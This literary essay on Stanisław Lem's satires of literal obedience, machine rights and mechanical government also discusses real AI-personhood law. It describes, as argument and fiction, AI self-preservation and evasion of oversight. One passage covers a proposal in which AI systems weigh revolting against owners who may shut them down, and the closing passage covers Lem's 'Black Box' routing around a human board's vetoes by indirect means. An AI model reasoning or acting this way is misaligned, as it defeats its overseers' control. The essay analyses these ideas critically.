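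Several American states have excluded artificial intelligence from personhood by law, including Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a statute that forbids its public bodies to recognize personhood in artificial intelligence, land, weather, plants or "an astronomical object", among other things. Mattrass would be excluded on at least two of these grounds. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 resembles Lem's satire in its detail. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies.

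Judges have mostly reached similar results without new statutes. The British Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that only a person can be an inventor under patent law, which would exclude a machine such as Nuddlegg's Wash-o-matic. An American appeals court ruled in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. As of 2026, the law generally treats an AI system as property or a service and holds people or companies responsible for it.

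These laws don't deal with the front companies that defeat the thirteen-name Act. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could already set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. The program would then control the company and its property without owning either. Other lawyers doubt that this arrangement would last, partly because many states dissolve a company that has no members. Lem's machines avoid this problem by paying people to stay. Many citizens in the story make a living by renting out their legal personhood, and the electronic millionaires employ human secretaries, accountants and even laundresses.

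### Who is left in the hall

Tichy attends a special session of the bar association on the Mattrass case. The first speaker says they must decide whether they are dealing with a man, a robot, a state, a planet, some children, a conspiracy, a demonstration or an uprising. If Mattrass is only an unlawful crowd of robots, the traffic regulations apply instead of international law. Professor Pingerling thinks Mattrass has founded a state if he was sane at the time. An older man shouts that the citizens may be sane even if the founder was not, and that history offers plenty of examples. He adds that space law allows arrests only on planets and ships. Mattrass is on a planet, so the government must ask for his extradition, but he is also the planet, so there is nobody to ask.

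In six hours, about twenty speakers prove both that Mattrass exists and that he doesn't, and both that he has broken many laws and that he has broken none. Judge Wubblehorn reasons that the robots are neither Mattrass nor human and are therefore nobody, so the nebula is empty. By now the lawyers are hitting one another. Then someone shouts that electronic brains disguised as jurists are present and must leave, because they are bound to be biased.

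The chairman walks round with a small compass and throws out anyone who attracts the needle. Half the hall empties. Tichy has to discard his penknife, his tin opener, a metal tea infuser and, in the Hungarian translation, the clips from his sock suspenders before he stops attracting the needle. Another forty-three robots go. Then the organizers bring in an X-ray machine, which finds plastic, nylon, crystal and straw beneath the well-cut suits. Only Tichy and the chairman remain. Tichy takes the compass, and its needle points at the chairman. He taps the chairman's stomach, hears it ring, throws him out and goes home.

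Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the English edition, summarized this as the robots becoming lawyers for both sides. That summary is fair, and it weakens the accusation of bias, since disguised jurists working for Mattrass would presumably have agreed about something. The compass detects only iron, which is a poor proxy for partiality. It nearly gets Tichy expelled for carrying a tin opener, yet it would have missed a human lawyer whom the washing machines were paying. The hammer in Congress has the same weakness, because it would find another Guggenshyne but not the members whom Lem describes as friends of big industry.

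The worry about independence is still real. Guggenshyne killed a bill that would have kept his own kind in the scrapyard, and the voters did not know he had a stake in it. Farmers vote on farm bills too, but they don't hide that they are farmers. In a harmless real case, reported by the Associated Press in 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters before its sponsor revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Councillors had read the text and could have rejected it, so the city had not lost control of its laws. But they did not learn that ChatGPT had drafted the ordinance until it was already law.

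Lem's jurists also discover too late that their colleagues are electronic. If the association had checked its members years earlier, it could have decided which questions the electronic ones should not vote on. By the night of the conference, the entire profession is electronic, and expelling the electronic members leaves only a space traveller to interpret the law.

### The case for giving machines rights

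Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people would be safer if future AI systems that can plan, and whose goals differ from ours, had some rights. Under present law such a system is property, so people may switch it off, alter its goals or take everything it produces. A system that can foresee this has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee the attack have a reason to switch it off sooner. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the washing-machine manufacturers, but with far more at stake.

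As a remedy, they propose giving the machines ordinary private rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They expect less from a bare promise not to harm the machines, because people would often gain by breaking it, whereas trade gives both sides something to lose. To use invented numbers, suppose a machine values a successful revolt at 100 and a failed one at 0, and has a 30 per cent chance of success. Revolt is then worth 30 to it. If staying peaceful is worth only 10, because its owner may scrap it at any time, it revolts. If it can keep its earnings and spend them, peace may be worth 40, and it stays peaceful. People also gain if the machine is worth more to them as a trading partner than as scrap.

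If the machine's chance of success in the same example rises to 60 per cent, revolt is worth 60 and the rights are no longer enough to deter it. Salib and Goldstein offer the rights as a way to reduce the danger, not abolish it. Their argument works only if AI systems care about their future and expect the courts to uphold the bargain, but the systems need not be conscious or deserve anything.

Lem treats the growth of machine rights as comedy, but his Congress never tries the policy Salib and Goldstein propose. It starts with punishments, lets other rights follow by accident, and takes away the machines' property once they have some. A machine that earns money honestly must then hide it as carefully as one that steals. During the shortage of spare parts, robbers strip peaceful robots in the street, and the machines' associations help to pay for illegal factories. But some of the plot supports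 Salib and Goldstein. The Wash-o-matic takes out a patent, and other machines picket Congress to have existing law enforced, much as people would if they stood to gain from a working legal system.

Other parts of the plot count against the proposal. The richest machines acquire human employees and front companies, and could presumably hire lobbyists too. Salib and Goldstein don't ask for votes for AI systems, but property buys influence without votes. If AI systems came to earn more than people, their property rights could hasten the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The washers also joined gangs before any statute took their property, so mistreatment cannot explain all their crimes. None of this is evidence about real machines, since Lem could make his washers behave however he liked and had a comic reason to make them break their contracts.

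His most useful objection concerns identity, because trade keeps the peace only if a party that breaks its word is still there to lose business afterwards. Hindendrupl's washer takes itself apart and forgets what it promised, and Mattrass could leave his debts with one of his three hundred thousand selves. People can disappear too, but less easily. A law that let machines make contracts would need to deal with this, for example by requiring each machine to pay a deposit before it could trade. The women whom Hindendrupl's washer swindled could then have claimed their money from the deposit, even after the washer had taken itself apart.

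## Other stories by Lem about literal obedience and mechanical rule

The Phools suffer at once from hunger, a careless request, a powerful machine and neighbours they cannot trust. In other stories Lem keeps some of these and drops the rest, which makes it easier to see which of them does the harm. Lem decided how every story came out and usually wanted it to be funny, so comparing the stories can't show what would happen on a real planet, but it can show what he thought would go wrong and whether his reasons are good.

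### Torture by kind people

In the Twenty-second Voyage, the literal obedience comes from living creatures rather than a machine. While searching the galaxy for a lost penknife, Tichy meets an elderly Dominican, Father Lacimón in the Spanish translation, who supervises missions to other planets. Lacimón tells him about the Memnogs, the gentlest and most obliging creatures in the universe. Their missionary, Father Oribacio, preached to them day and night, most often about the lives of the martyrs. The eldest Memnog asked him whether anyone willing to suffer martyrdom goes to heaven, and whether he would like to be a saint himself. Oribacio said that he would, though a poor sinner could hardly hope for it. The Memnogs promised to help, took him gently but firmly by the arms, and tortured him to death, using only the methods he had described most enthusiastically.

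Lacimón found them in tears. When he told them they had damned their souls, they said they knew. Oribacio had taught them that a good Christian refuses his neighbour nothing. They had begged him on their knees to soften the rule, but he insisted it had no exceptions. So they gave up their own salvation to secure his. They had also collected money for his canonization.

Unlike the Phools' Machine, the Memnogs care about their victim more than about themselves, but they misinterpret his protests. Oribacio struggles and screams, but he has taught them to humble the body to raise the spirit, so they attribute the screams to his lower, bodily part. They also refuse to believe that their priest could say one thing and think another. When they remind him of his principles, he answers with a single word that they cannot find in the prayer books or in Scripture. In Wiener's terms, the screams are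 feedback that Oribacio has trained the Memnogs to ignore.

The Memnogs have a good defence on their own premises, because a day of torture matters little if a martyr goes to heaven for ever. Lacimón calls them criminals but never shows them a mistake in this reasoning. He could have pointed out that Catholic tradition reserves martyrdom for people killed out of hatred for the faith, and that the Memnogs acted out of devotion to it. A careful literalist could have met that objection by getting an enemy of the Church to kill Oribacio. A stronger objection is that Oribacio agreed to become a saint without knowing how the Memnogs meant to arrange it, much as the Phools at the Palace door agreed to enjoy themselves without knowing what that would involve.

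Lacimón's other trouble is the planet Arpetusa, whose people have heard that sex is a sin. All of them have taken vows of chastity and entered religious orders. The factories and farms have too few workers, famine is approaching, and the population will die out. Lacimón complains that the Church has put the soul above worldly affairs for two thousand years, but nobody ever took it literally. The teaching had been safe on Earth because most people disobeyed it. Many ordinary rules also depend on people not following them strictly, which is why railway workers can stop the trains by obeying every regulation.

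Lacimón reasons no better than his converts. Some planets are so well educated that his missionaries come back as atheists, and he has covered that part of his star map with white paper. He rather likes the idea of a crusade, and says that blowing up those planets, burning the books and killing everyone might save the principle of loving one's neighbour. His crusade would leave no neighbour unloved because everyone would be dead, just as the Phools' cities have no hungry citizens because they are empty.

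### A machine that can do Nothing

The machine in "How the World Was Saved" takes instructions literally but does not run a government. The story belongs to *The Cyberiad*, Lem's tales about Trurl and Klapaucius, two robot engineers who can build almost anything. Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon* reproduces Michael Kandel's English version. Trurl builds a machine that can make anything beginning with N. It makes needles, noodles and noses, but it refuses to make natrium, the Latin name for sodium. It explains that if foreign names counted, it would have to be able to make everything.

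Klapaucius, annoyed by Trurl's boasting, asks the machine for Nature and gets a front yard full of quarrelling naturalists. Then he orders it to do Nothing. It sits still, and Trurl says it has obeyed. Klapaucius replies that he meant Nothing with a capital letter, the active nonexistence of everything, rather than idleness. The machine says it knows what that is too and starts removing things from the world.

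The order has two literal readings. The machine chooses the harmless one first and turns to the dangerous one only because Klapaucius wants to win an argument. The first results are rather good, since the machine begins with N out of habit and removes nonsense, neglect, nausea and nepotism. Then things that begin with other letters start to disappear. Klapaucius screams at the machine to stop, and it does, but by then the sky is almost black and the worches and zits that adorned it are gone. The machine cannot bring them back because it can destroy anything but create only things that begin with N.

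The rest of the universe survives because the machine works slowly and obeys an order to stop, which the Phools' Machine would not do. It explains that if it had made Nothing all at once, nobody would have been left to admit that it was an efficient machine. Its wish for credit was not part of the order, and a purely literal machine would have finished before Klapaucius could speak.

Klapaucius goes home hoping that future generations won't notice the holes in the sky. They probably won't, since readers don't miss the vanished worches. People measure a loss against what they remember, so even a very large one can stop bothering anyone within a lifetime.

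### Everyone alike

In the Eleventh Voyage, a computer rules a planet of robots that hate human beings. Tichy goes among them disguised as a robot. According to the reference article *The Star Diaries*, he eventually discovers that all the robots are disguised humans. Each of them sees only metal faces and hears only abuse of humanity, so he stays disguised and joins in, which gives the others the same reason to do so.

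Fear of their neighbours also drives the Phools' night of denunciations, but the disguised humans in the Eleventh Voyage have an easier way out. If they all learned at the same moment that none of them was a robot, most of the danger would disappear. The Phools' neighbours really could call the automata, so learning more about those neighbours would not have made anyone safe. Still, the first disguised human to take off his helmet runs the whole risk for everybody else.

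In the Thirteenth Voyage, the inhabitants of Panta all have the same face and exchange jobs, homes and families every midnight, though no machine rules them. They claim to have abolished death, because another engineer or father always takes the empty place. On the neighbouring planet of Pinta, the authorities want everyone to live under water. Jarzębski (1983), in *Science fiction a polityka*, his study of politics in Lem's fiction, groups this voyage with works in which rulers cut off from society think up one mad scheme after another and torment citizens by forcing happiness on them.

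Panta's system has some advantages. Nobody is stuck with the worst job for life, and a bad boss is gone by morning. Ancient Athens filled many public offices by lot for short terms, partly to keep anyone from holding on to power. But the Pantans also rotate roles that are valuable only if they last. A Pantan child has a different father each day, and a patient's surgeon may have had another job the day before.

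Uniformity does some good in another story from *The Cyberiad* (Lem, 1965; Spanish translation, *Ciberíada*). Trurl and Klapaucius visit two warlike kings who both want new weapons. Klapaucius tells his king that discipline means carrying out orders to the letter, and that nobody obeys anyone as gladly as he obeys himself. He therefore proposes giving each soldier a plug in front and a socket behind. At the order "Unite!", a whole army becomes one mind that commands itself. Its intelligence grows with its numbers, so a platoon is as clever as a sergeant and a battalion as clever as a colonel. Trurl sells the same invention to the other king.

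The troops drill perfectly, but afterward the companies lean out of their barrack windows and discuss the nature of truth, and the two armies eventually become too wise to fight. Perfect obedience keeps the peace here because no general remains outside the army to obey. Nobody asked the soldiers whether they wanted to be joined into one philosophical mind, and Klapaucius warns that they must never separate again. They are still better off than the discs, and better off than they would have been after the war.

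### Happiness by design

One of these kings also believes that laughing makes people happy, rather than the reverse, so his subjects must say aloud that everything is going splendidly. He has replaced "Good day" with "How nice", although children under fourteen may say "Olé!" and old people "Congratulations!" When he drives through the streets in a carriage shaped like a battleship, the cheering delights him. His decree has made cheerful greetings useless as a proxy for happiness, since contented and miserable subjects now say the same thing.

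In Lem's "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness", Trurl builds artificial societies and tries to make their members truly happy, but every attempt fails. Jarzębski sees engineers like him as a parody of the politician. They want a society that runs smoothly, repairs itself and needs no further attention. Their recipes are the sort a small boy might think of: everyone should love everyone else, everyone should be wise and talented, or anyone who hurts another person should feel the pain himself. They never work out the consequences. When a society goes wrong, its makers try to cover up their mistakes and would be glad to get rid of the population too.

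Lem's "Altruizine" is about a drug that makes people share one another's feelings. An invented example shows how this could increase suffering. Suppose nine villagers are mildly content, at +1 each, and the tenth has a toothache, at −20, so the village total is −11. If everybody feels everything, each of the ten is at −11, and the total falls to −110. If the original total were positive, the drug would multiply the pleasure instead. The drug also gives the nine a strong reason to stop the pain they share. They could fetch a dentist, but driving the sufferer out of the village would relieve them just as well and might be quicker.

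Greater skill can make matters worse. *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good* opens with the remark that fame is silent about failures, even those that are "the product of a great perfection". Trurl builds a tiny kingdom in a box for a deposed tyrant to play with. He builds it so well that the miniature subjects can really suffer, which they could not have done in a cruder toy.

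*Stanisława Lema archeologia przyszłości. Przypadek Kongresu futurologicznego* (Hryniewicz, 2025) quotes a 1970 passage in which Lem gave a general reason for distrusting such projects. He argued that a civilization which sets out to improve its culture by technical means destroys the values it takes over. Nobody can object rationally, he said, because the improvements are rational and the old values cannot be proved by science or logic. The warning fits Panta, where the new arrangements are efficient and the only reason to keep the same father is sentiment. But science can't prove that suffering is bad either, so an engineer who wants to reduce it is also relying on an unprovable value, and his critics may appeal to theirs. And some improvements engineers have made to whole cities, such as sewers, have done little damage to anything worth keeping.

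### A world in which blows do not land

*Observation on the Spot* (1982) contains a more careful plan. In the novel, Tichy visits Entia, a planet of intelligent birds. *Betryzacja i etykosfera* (Kobiela, 2022) discusses the plan alongside the teaching of Xirax, an Entian philosopher who calls our world unjust to living things because it is easier to destroy than to create, to torment than to make happy, and to kill than to revive. (Klapaucius learned the same about worches.) In Xirax's view, doing good and doing harm would be equally easy in an impartial world, and in a kind one it would be easier to save a life than to take it.

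Luzania, one of Entia's two hostile states, tries to build a kind world. Its engineers have filled the surroundings with microscopic logical devices called *bystry*, from a Polish word for "quick-witted". Together these devices make up the ethicsphere, an environment meant to make wrongdoing impossible in the way that the laws of nature make it impossible to fall upwards. A Luzanian who tries to assault someone cannot succeed.

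The director of the institute responsible for the system demonstrates it by asking Tichy to slap him. When Tichy swings, his jacket sleeve stiffens like a tin pipe, then softens as he gives up the idea. The director explains that a person who intends to attack has adrenaline in his blood, slightly tensed muscles and a different electric charge on his skin, and the *bystry* respond to these signs. Tichy takes off the jacket and feels his shirt begin to respond. To the director's delight, he takes off the shirt too and swings again, but his feet shoot apart and he falls flat. The system also softens collisions, breaks down poisons and prevents disease.

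There is a strong case for the ethicsphere. Electrical fuses prevent fires without the consent of whoever is overloading the socket, and hardly anyone feels oppressed by them. Lem, who had lived through the German occupation, gives the stronger lines in the novel to a speaker who asks whether it isn't better if nobody can make a lampshade out of anybody. The speaker admits that some people will be very unhappy without the unhappiness of others, but would let them be unhappy. The ethicsphere also leaves people's minds alone, so Luzanians may still hate their neighbours and wish them dead. In Lem's earlier novel *Return from the Stars*, by contrast, people undergo a compulsory treatment in early life, called betrization, after which killing somebody does not occur to them. It also reduces their willingness to risk their own lives by 87 per cent on average, and an astronaut who comes home after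 127 years finds a safe and shallow society.

In the novel, a computer that simulates the philosopher Bertrand Russell argues against the ethicsphere, calling it a huge number of invisible straitjackets. It says that every sufficiently powerful drive for universal happiness ends in the building of prisons. Kobiela replies that a prison takes away a person's freedom, while the ethicsphere only makes harmful acts ineffective. Lem himself complained that the compulsion comes from outside, so people behave well without any morality of their own. That is true, but a man whose sleeve stops him from committing murder loses little, and his intended victim loses nothing. Moral teaching is not a safe alternative in Lem's work either, since Oribacio's lessons turned gentle creatures into torturers.

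Other doubts are harder to answer. The *bystry* detect anger and fear, which are proxies for wrongdoing. A calm swindler shows neither, and a person can ruin someone lawfully without violence. An ethicsphere on the Phools' planet would have kept the starving labourers from storming the warehouses, but it would not have stopped the owners, who attacked nobody, from starving them. People who think the ethicsphere is unjust cannot disobey it as they could an ordinary law, so it matters a great deal who decides what it should prevent.

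The Luzanians are not content. Some travel to the rival state to spend time away from *bystry*. Others kidnap Tichy and try to kill him, choosing him because he is new to the system and it may not protect him properly. The ethicsphere may not be to blame for all of this. Kobiela points out that Luzania also has a peculiar political order, so the novel does not isolate the ethicsphere's effects. He adds that critics judge the ethicsphere as a moral project, when it is mainly a safety measure and should be judged by whether it works. Lem found its synthetic goodness "highly suspect" but would not say whether it was worth having, because he thought the question had no answer in the abstract.

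### The monks who do nothing

In the Twenty-first Voyage, Lem describes robot monks who could impose a good outcome on a whole planet but decline to. Tichy stays with the monks, who live in disused sewers after their makers threw them away. Their superior tells him in confidence that another monastery has discovered how to convert the entire planet instantly, without stupefying anyone, and that there is no defence against the method. The monks will not use it. He says that they could get everything they want, and that refusing is the only way left for them to show their faith.

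He has already told Tichy why later approval would not settle the matter. Two hundred years earlier, a robot priest debated with a computer that did not believe in God. The computer listened politely, then asked for a thousandth of a second to inform the priest in turn, and by the end of it the priest had lost his faith. His brothers could have restored it by the same means, but he refused, and they respected his refusal. Whichever side acts first decides what the priest will want afterwards. If the monks converted the planet, its people would no doubt be grateful, as the last Phools were on the Palace steps.

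A believer who thought that souls were at stake could call this desertion. The Memnogs, certainly, would have pressed the button.

### Who can make it stop

| Story | Who obeys | Goal | Who consents | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memnogs (Twenty-second Voyage) | The missionary's flock | Sainthood for him | He agrees to sainthood, not to torture | His life and, as they believe, their souls |
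| Arpetusans (Twenty-second Voyage) | A whole people | Salvation | Everyone | The next generation |
| "How the World Was Saved" | The N machine | Nothing | Klapaucius, on behalf of the universe | Most of the sky |
| Eleventh Voyage | People disguised as robots | Passing for robots | Nobody freely | Trust |
| Panta (Thirteenth Voyage) | All the inhabitants | Sameness | Hard to say, as nobody keeps one life for long | Lasting ties |
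| "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness" | Artificial societies | Happiness | Only Trurl | The societies that fail |
| *Observation on the Spot* | Clothes, floors and air | Safety | Some Luzanians, while others try to escape | The power to do harm, including in a just cause |
| Monks (Twenty-first Voyage) | Nobody, as the monks refuse | Conversion of the planet | Nobody is asked | Nothing |

In several of these stories, somebody pursues a goal on other people's behalf and their protests do not stop him. The Memnogs disregard Oribacio's screams, the disguised humans dare not protest, and Trurl's creatures have no say in his plans. The harm does not require a machine, since the Memnogs cause it without one, or a bad goal, since people want sainthood, happiness and safety. The N machine does stop when Klapaucius screams at it, and most of the universe survives. The monks refrain from converting others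 because nobody would be left afterwards who wanted to object.

Lem could imagine a good result without anybody's consent, as with the joined-up soldiers, but the Arpetusans show that consent does not guarantee one. Nobody overrules them and any of them could leave the monastery at any time, but they will die out because none of them wants to leave.

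## Whether the satire is aimed at machines or at societies

The Memnogs tortured their missionary without any machine, so a reader may wonder how much the Phools' machine had to do with their disaster. Critics have found capitalism, communism and the abuse of reason among the targets of Lem's early satire, which may also have a darker source in his wartime life.

### What three censors saw

Three Polish censors passed *Sesame and Other Stories* in 1954 without objection. Wołk, quoting Budrowska's study of the censorship, reports that they saw the book almost entirely as criticism of social and political relations under capitalism, especially in the United States. They classified it as reading for young people.

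The Twenty-fourth Voyage supports reading the satire as aimed at capitalist societies. The Phools starve beside full warehouses because nobody may touch the owners' property. When Tichy suggests common ownership, which Polish schoolchildren in 1953 would have known as the correct answer, his Phool is horrified. The French novelist Anatole France joked in 1894 that the law equally forbids rich and poor to sleep under bridges. The Phools' law is similarly impartial, since it protects everyone's property rights, even though the labourers own no factories. "The Washing Machine Tragedy" suits this reading at least as well. Its firms spy on each other and sell washing machines modelled on film stars, and its American Congress includes several friends of big industry.

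Lem may have included some of the anti-capitalism to satisfy the censors. Wołk notes that Polish writers, including Lem, used attacks on imperialism to get their work past them. Lem withdrew the Twenty-sixth Voyage in 1961, in Wołk's view because its anti-Americanism went further than this required. But he kept the story of the Phools and their hungry labourers, so he probably meant its criticism of capitalism.

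The second half fits less well. A satire aimed only at capitalism would have had the Machine serve the owners, but Lem's Machine turns them into discs along with everyone else. Such a satire also wouldn't have needed a machine, since the labourers were already dying under the old laws. The censors' verdict doesn't help much here because it covered a whole volume. A censor who had spotted something dangerous in the book and enjoyed it could also have protected it best by writing exactly what these three wrote, though there is no sign that any of them was trying to protect it.

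### The allusions they missed

Wołk finds the censors' lack of insight astonishing. The Machine's plan to give the Phools better bodies and a perfect order reminds him of communist propaganda about the "new man", and the offer to collect anyone's neighbour or brother reminds him of a state that encouraged denunciation. The Rainbow Palace may also allude to the Palace of Culture and Science, which Soviet builders were then putting up in Warsaw. Lem calls it a *dworzec*, a word that now usually means a railway station in Polish but sounds like *dvorets*, the Russian for "palace". The Machine collects marble, granite, jasper and sacks of gold for a building unlike any the Phools have seen.

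The Machine's official title begins with the word "Voluntary". Lem made similar jokes with the word "free" in the Thirteenth Voyage, which Wołk connects with the political thaw of 1956. The police forces of Pinta and Panta both have "free" in their names, which Wołk reads as mocking Poland's own police, the Citizens' Militia. Official doctrine on Pinta holds that water is not wet because fish do not find it wet, and Tichy gets into trouble there for owning a tin of sprats. The punishment for such offences is "free sculpting". These jokes make it more likely that "Voluntary", written three years earlier, was a joke of the same kind.

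In June 1956 the Kraków censors raised doubts about part of the Thirteenth Voyage. Pinta, where the story is set, has secret charges and compulsory optimism, but no factory owners to distract a censor. The factory owners in the Phools' story may well have helped it get past the censors, whether or not Lem intended this.

Those owners are a problem for the communist reading too. Communists took factories from people like them, whereas the Phools' owners call in the Machine to keep theirs. The denunciations could also refer to the German occupation, when informers were a mortal danger and Lem was living on false papers. Nor is Stalin the only possible model for a ruler who destroys a place to improve it. A governor in Saltykov-Shchedrin's *The History of a Town* knocks down the old town and builds a new one somewhere else.

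Wołk thinks it too simple to read Pinta and Panta as the two sides in the Cold War, because Panta has little in common with a Western democracy. He also considers the whole series that includes "The Washing Machine Tragedy" politically innocent. The story's lame appliances queuing for spare parts must have looked familiar to Polish shoppers, but that is weak evidence for a political reading.

### The murder of Lwów's Jews

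Gajewska (2016), in *Zagłada i gwiazdy* ("The Holocaust and the Stars"), looks beyond the politics of the 1950s to the Second World War. In the late 1940s Lem wrote realistic stories about wartime violence, but the censors prevented him from collecting them in a book. Gajewska argues that he continued to address the subject in his science fiction through allusions and comparisons. She looks for traces of it in seemingly purposeless anecdotes, sudden plot turns and grotesque visions. In her view, this indirect approach let Lem get past the censors and express his terror as a target of the killing and one of its few surviving witnesses.

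Gajewska makes this claim about his fiction in general. The abstract and chapter headings of her book don't mention the Phools. In an earlier article on *Sesame*, which Wołk cites, she concentrated on how the other stories in the volume exaggerate the formulas of socialist realism. So the comparison that follows should not be attributed to her.

The comparison with the Nazi camps is easy to make, and the likeness is there whether or not Lem intended it. The story has a band, a promise of something pleasant and a building from which nobody comes out. In 1942 the Germans deported tens of thousands of Jews from Lwów to the killing centre at Bełżec, where the guards told them they were going to bathe. At the Janowska camp in Lwów, the SS made an orchestra of prisoners play during killings.

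The voluntary clause counts strongly against this reading. The Germans and their helpers drove people onto the trains with guns, dogs and whips, and a joke about victims who stroll in to see what is on offer would be vile if Lem had meant the people on those trains. The Machine also hates nobody and selects no group, since it begins with whoever turns up and intends to finish with the archpriest. The Plenum fits the reading better, since its comfortable members accept the labourers' fate once they see it solves a problem for them.

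The lawyers' conference in "The Washing Machine Tragedy" may be a better place to look for traces of the war. The lawyers use a compass and an X-ray machine to find and expel colleagues who are passing as human. The Nazis began to remove Jewish lawyers from the German bar in 1933, and Lem survived by passing as someone else. One section of Gajewska's book is titled "Selection of Robots". But robots disguised as people are also a stock joke, and the scene ends as farce when nearly everyone in the hall turns out to be electronic. Many stories about disguise would resemble this history in some way, so one resemblance is weak evidence. Gajewska's argument doesn't depend on this scene, since it draws on many of Lem's books and on archival research into his family.

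### Good logic from a bad premise

Wołk lists the political allusions but concludes that *The Star Diaries* has wider targets: social mechanisms that too easily become rigid, totalitarian ambitions, and excessive faith in reason. He quotes the critic Mojsak, who describes Polish satire of this kind as a rationalist's criticism of rationalism. In Mojsak's view, the pursuit of consistency endangers reason because it leads to the exclusion of whatever does not fit. He says such satire grew out of life inside a closed and perfectly coherent system that carried its assumptions to the point of caricature. Even this general reading is therefore partly rooted in communist Poland.

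Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) is an older example of this kind of satire. It calmly recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, and gives figures for the number available and the cost of rearing them. Its arithmetic is sound if the reader accepts the premise that babies are livestock. Lem's Phools reason in the same way from their principle of free initiative. The State Department's lawyers try to do the same in Mattrass's case, but they keep changing the principle.

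Swift also liked to show people through the eyes of strangers. In the Eighth Voyage, Earth applies to join the United Planets and the other delegates look into its record. A scientific classification puts humanity among the aberrant life forms as *Monstroteratum Furiosum*, a bald creature from the darkest corner of the galaxy that calls itself *Homo sapiens*. Kett-O’Connor, O’Connor and Mallett (2021) describe the voyage as a satire on human violence and absurdity, and think that in the collection as a whole Lem questions whether human intentions achieve much.

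This reading fits both of the central stories, but it also fits many others, because most satires show people reasoning badly. It also gives the Plenum too much credit. Its members are muddled, yet they always protect the owners' income. If they had simply followed logic too far, they would have accidentally reached a conclusion that was inconvenient for the owners.

### Three details and five readings

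A reader can also take the Machine literally, as a machine pursuing the goal it was given. Much of the plot would still work with a human tyrant in its place. But most tyrants keep a few favourites and want somebody left to rule, whereas the Machine has a plan for the planet after the last Phool has gone.

Anyone who reads the satire as aimed at machines has to explain why Lem spends so long on wages, profits and warehouses before the Machine appears, and why the Machine then behaves more like a vain court architect than a device.

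Critics form their readings after reading the story, so none of the five is strictly a prediction. A fair substitute is to ask what purpose the story's odder details would serve for a writer with only one of these aims.

| Reading | Refused remedies | Voluntary clause | Beauty of the patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Essential, as the owners cause the famine | Freedom on paper for people with nothing to eat | A rich man's taste, but otherwise unnecessary |
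| Communism | Cover for the censor | Official pretence that people have agreed | Parades and monumental buildings |
| Misuse of reason | Respectable arguments for cruelty | A principle kept in words only | Geometry valued above people |
| The Holocaust | The indifference of people who could have helped | Hard to explain except as deception | Hard to explain |
| Machines given goals | Needed only as the reason for building one | A constraint with a gap in it | The goal, reached to the letter |

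The voluntary clause fits nearly every reading, so it tells a critic little. The other two details are more informative. Lem gives the refused remedies more space than a satire only about machines would need, which suggests that he was also aiming at capitalism. But the Machine arranges the discs instead of stacking them in a heap, and a satire only about capitalism would not need that detail.

The readings conflict only when a critic claims that one of them explains everything. A critic who considers the capitalists a mere decoy, for example, has to explain who else on the planet would have commissioned the Machine. Together, the capitalist and communist readings describe a sequence in which people who refuse to share their property call in an absolute power to keep the hungry quiet, and it destroys them as well. Eleven years after publishing the story, Lem described the first part of that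 sequence in his own voice.

### Lem on machines that govern

Lem wrote *Dialogues* between 1954 and 1956, soon after the Phools, and published it in 1957. The title page lists "machines for governing" among the subjects discussed by Hylas and Philonous, two speakers Lem borrowed from the philosopher George Berkeley. In the seventh dialogue, Philonous treats a society as a set of parts connected by feedback. His chief worry is delay, because a regulator that receives information late keeps correcting a problem after it has passed.

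In an invented example of the effect, a town that aims to keep 100 tonnes of grain in store suddenly finds itself with 80. Each month, officials add or remove exactly the shortfall or excess given in their latest report. If the report is fresh, the store is back at 100 a month later. If it is a month old, the officials overshoot, and the store swings between 80 and 120 indefinitely. If it is two months old, the swings grow, and the store climbs to 140 and then falls to 20. The officials obey a sensible rule in all three cases, so the swings come from the delay in the reports.

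Philonous finds such delays in both systems he knows. Under capitalism, supply responds late to changes in demand. Under socialism, reports travel from the edges of the country to the centre, and orders travel back. Officials also pass decisions upward, until the few people at the top resemble a man who has to control his own heartbeat by concentrating on it. Philonous adds that a badly regulated society can last a long time if its rulers hold it together by force. In the eighth dialogue, he says that repression works by reducing the number of things each person can do, which makes the whole easier to predict. The discs are the extreme case, since a disc can do nothing. Philonous does not, however, worry about literal obedience in any of this.

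In *Dialogues*, Lem was still hopeful about regulating societies. Penguin's description of the English translation quotes his later remark about the "almost limitless cognitive optimism" he had felt on discovering cybernetics. It adds that he came to think his hopes naive, and that he wrote an essay for the second edition on the "sociopathology of governing" to amend what he had said about badly regulated societies. *Some Controversies around Technological Rationality in S. Lem’s Dialogues* is harsher. It finds a way of thinking that values carrying out ambitious cybernetic plans for its own sake, while the quality of human life seems to lose its importance. The same criticism might apply to the Plenum's Machine.

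In the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences, Polska Akademia Nauk (2017), Jarzębski divides Lem's career at about this point, between a young Lem who hoped that people would carry moral order into space and a later Lem who made fun of such orders. The Twenty-fourth Voyage complicates this division, because Lem mocked absolute order there in 1953, before he wrote the hopeful *Dialogues*.

*Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem's book on the future of technology, comes closer to describing a machine that obeys its instructions literally. Lem discusses a design by Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, for a steel mill whose automatic "brain" would keep it going as an organism keeps itself alive. Lem points out that such a brain could wreck a country's economy by running the mill so well that every competitor goes bankrupt. If the programmers add labour laws to its instructions,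 it will treat the workforce better, but may treat competitors or foreign steelmakers worse.

Under the heading "The Dangers of Electrocracy", Lem then considers putting a larger device in charge of all the others. This Black Box gets results by methods that nobody, including its designers, can describe. Its goal is a stable economy with a high standard of living. When population growth threatens this, it decides to put a harmless chemical that reduces fertility into the drinking water. Its instructions require it to publish its plans, so a human board finds out and stops it.

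After several such refusals, the Black Box turns to less direct methods. It detects that births fall as people use a certain medicine against tooth decay, so it promotes the medicine. In Lem's example, the medicine alters a gene, which lowers fertility only in combination with another gene altered by a cure for baldness. The board tests the tooth medicine on animals, which take nothing for baldness, and finds it harmless. The Black Box has broken no rule about secrecy, because it has detected only a correlation. Lem suggests that after a hundred years, the measures that brought prosperity may also have left every sixth child with a short tail.

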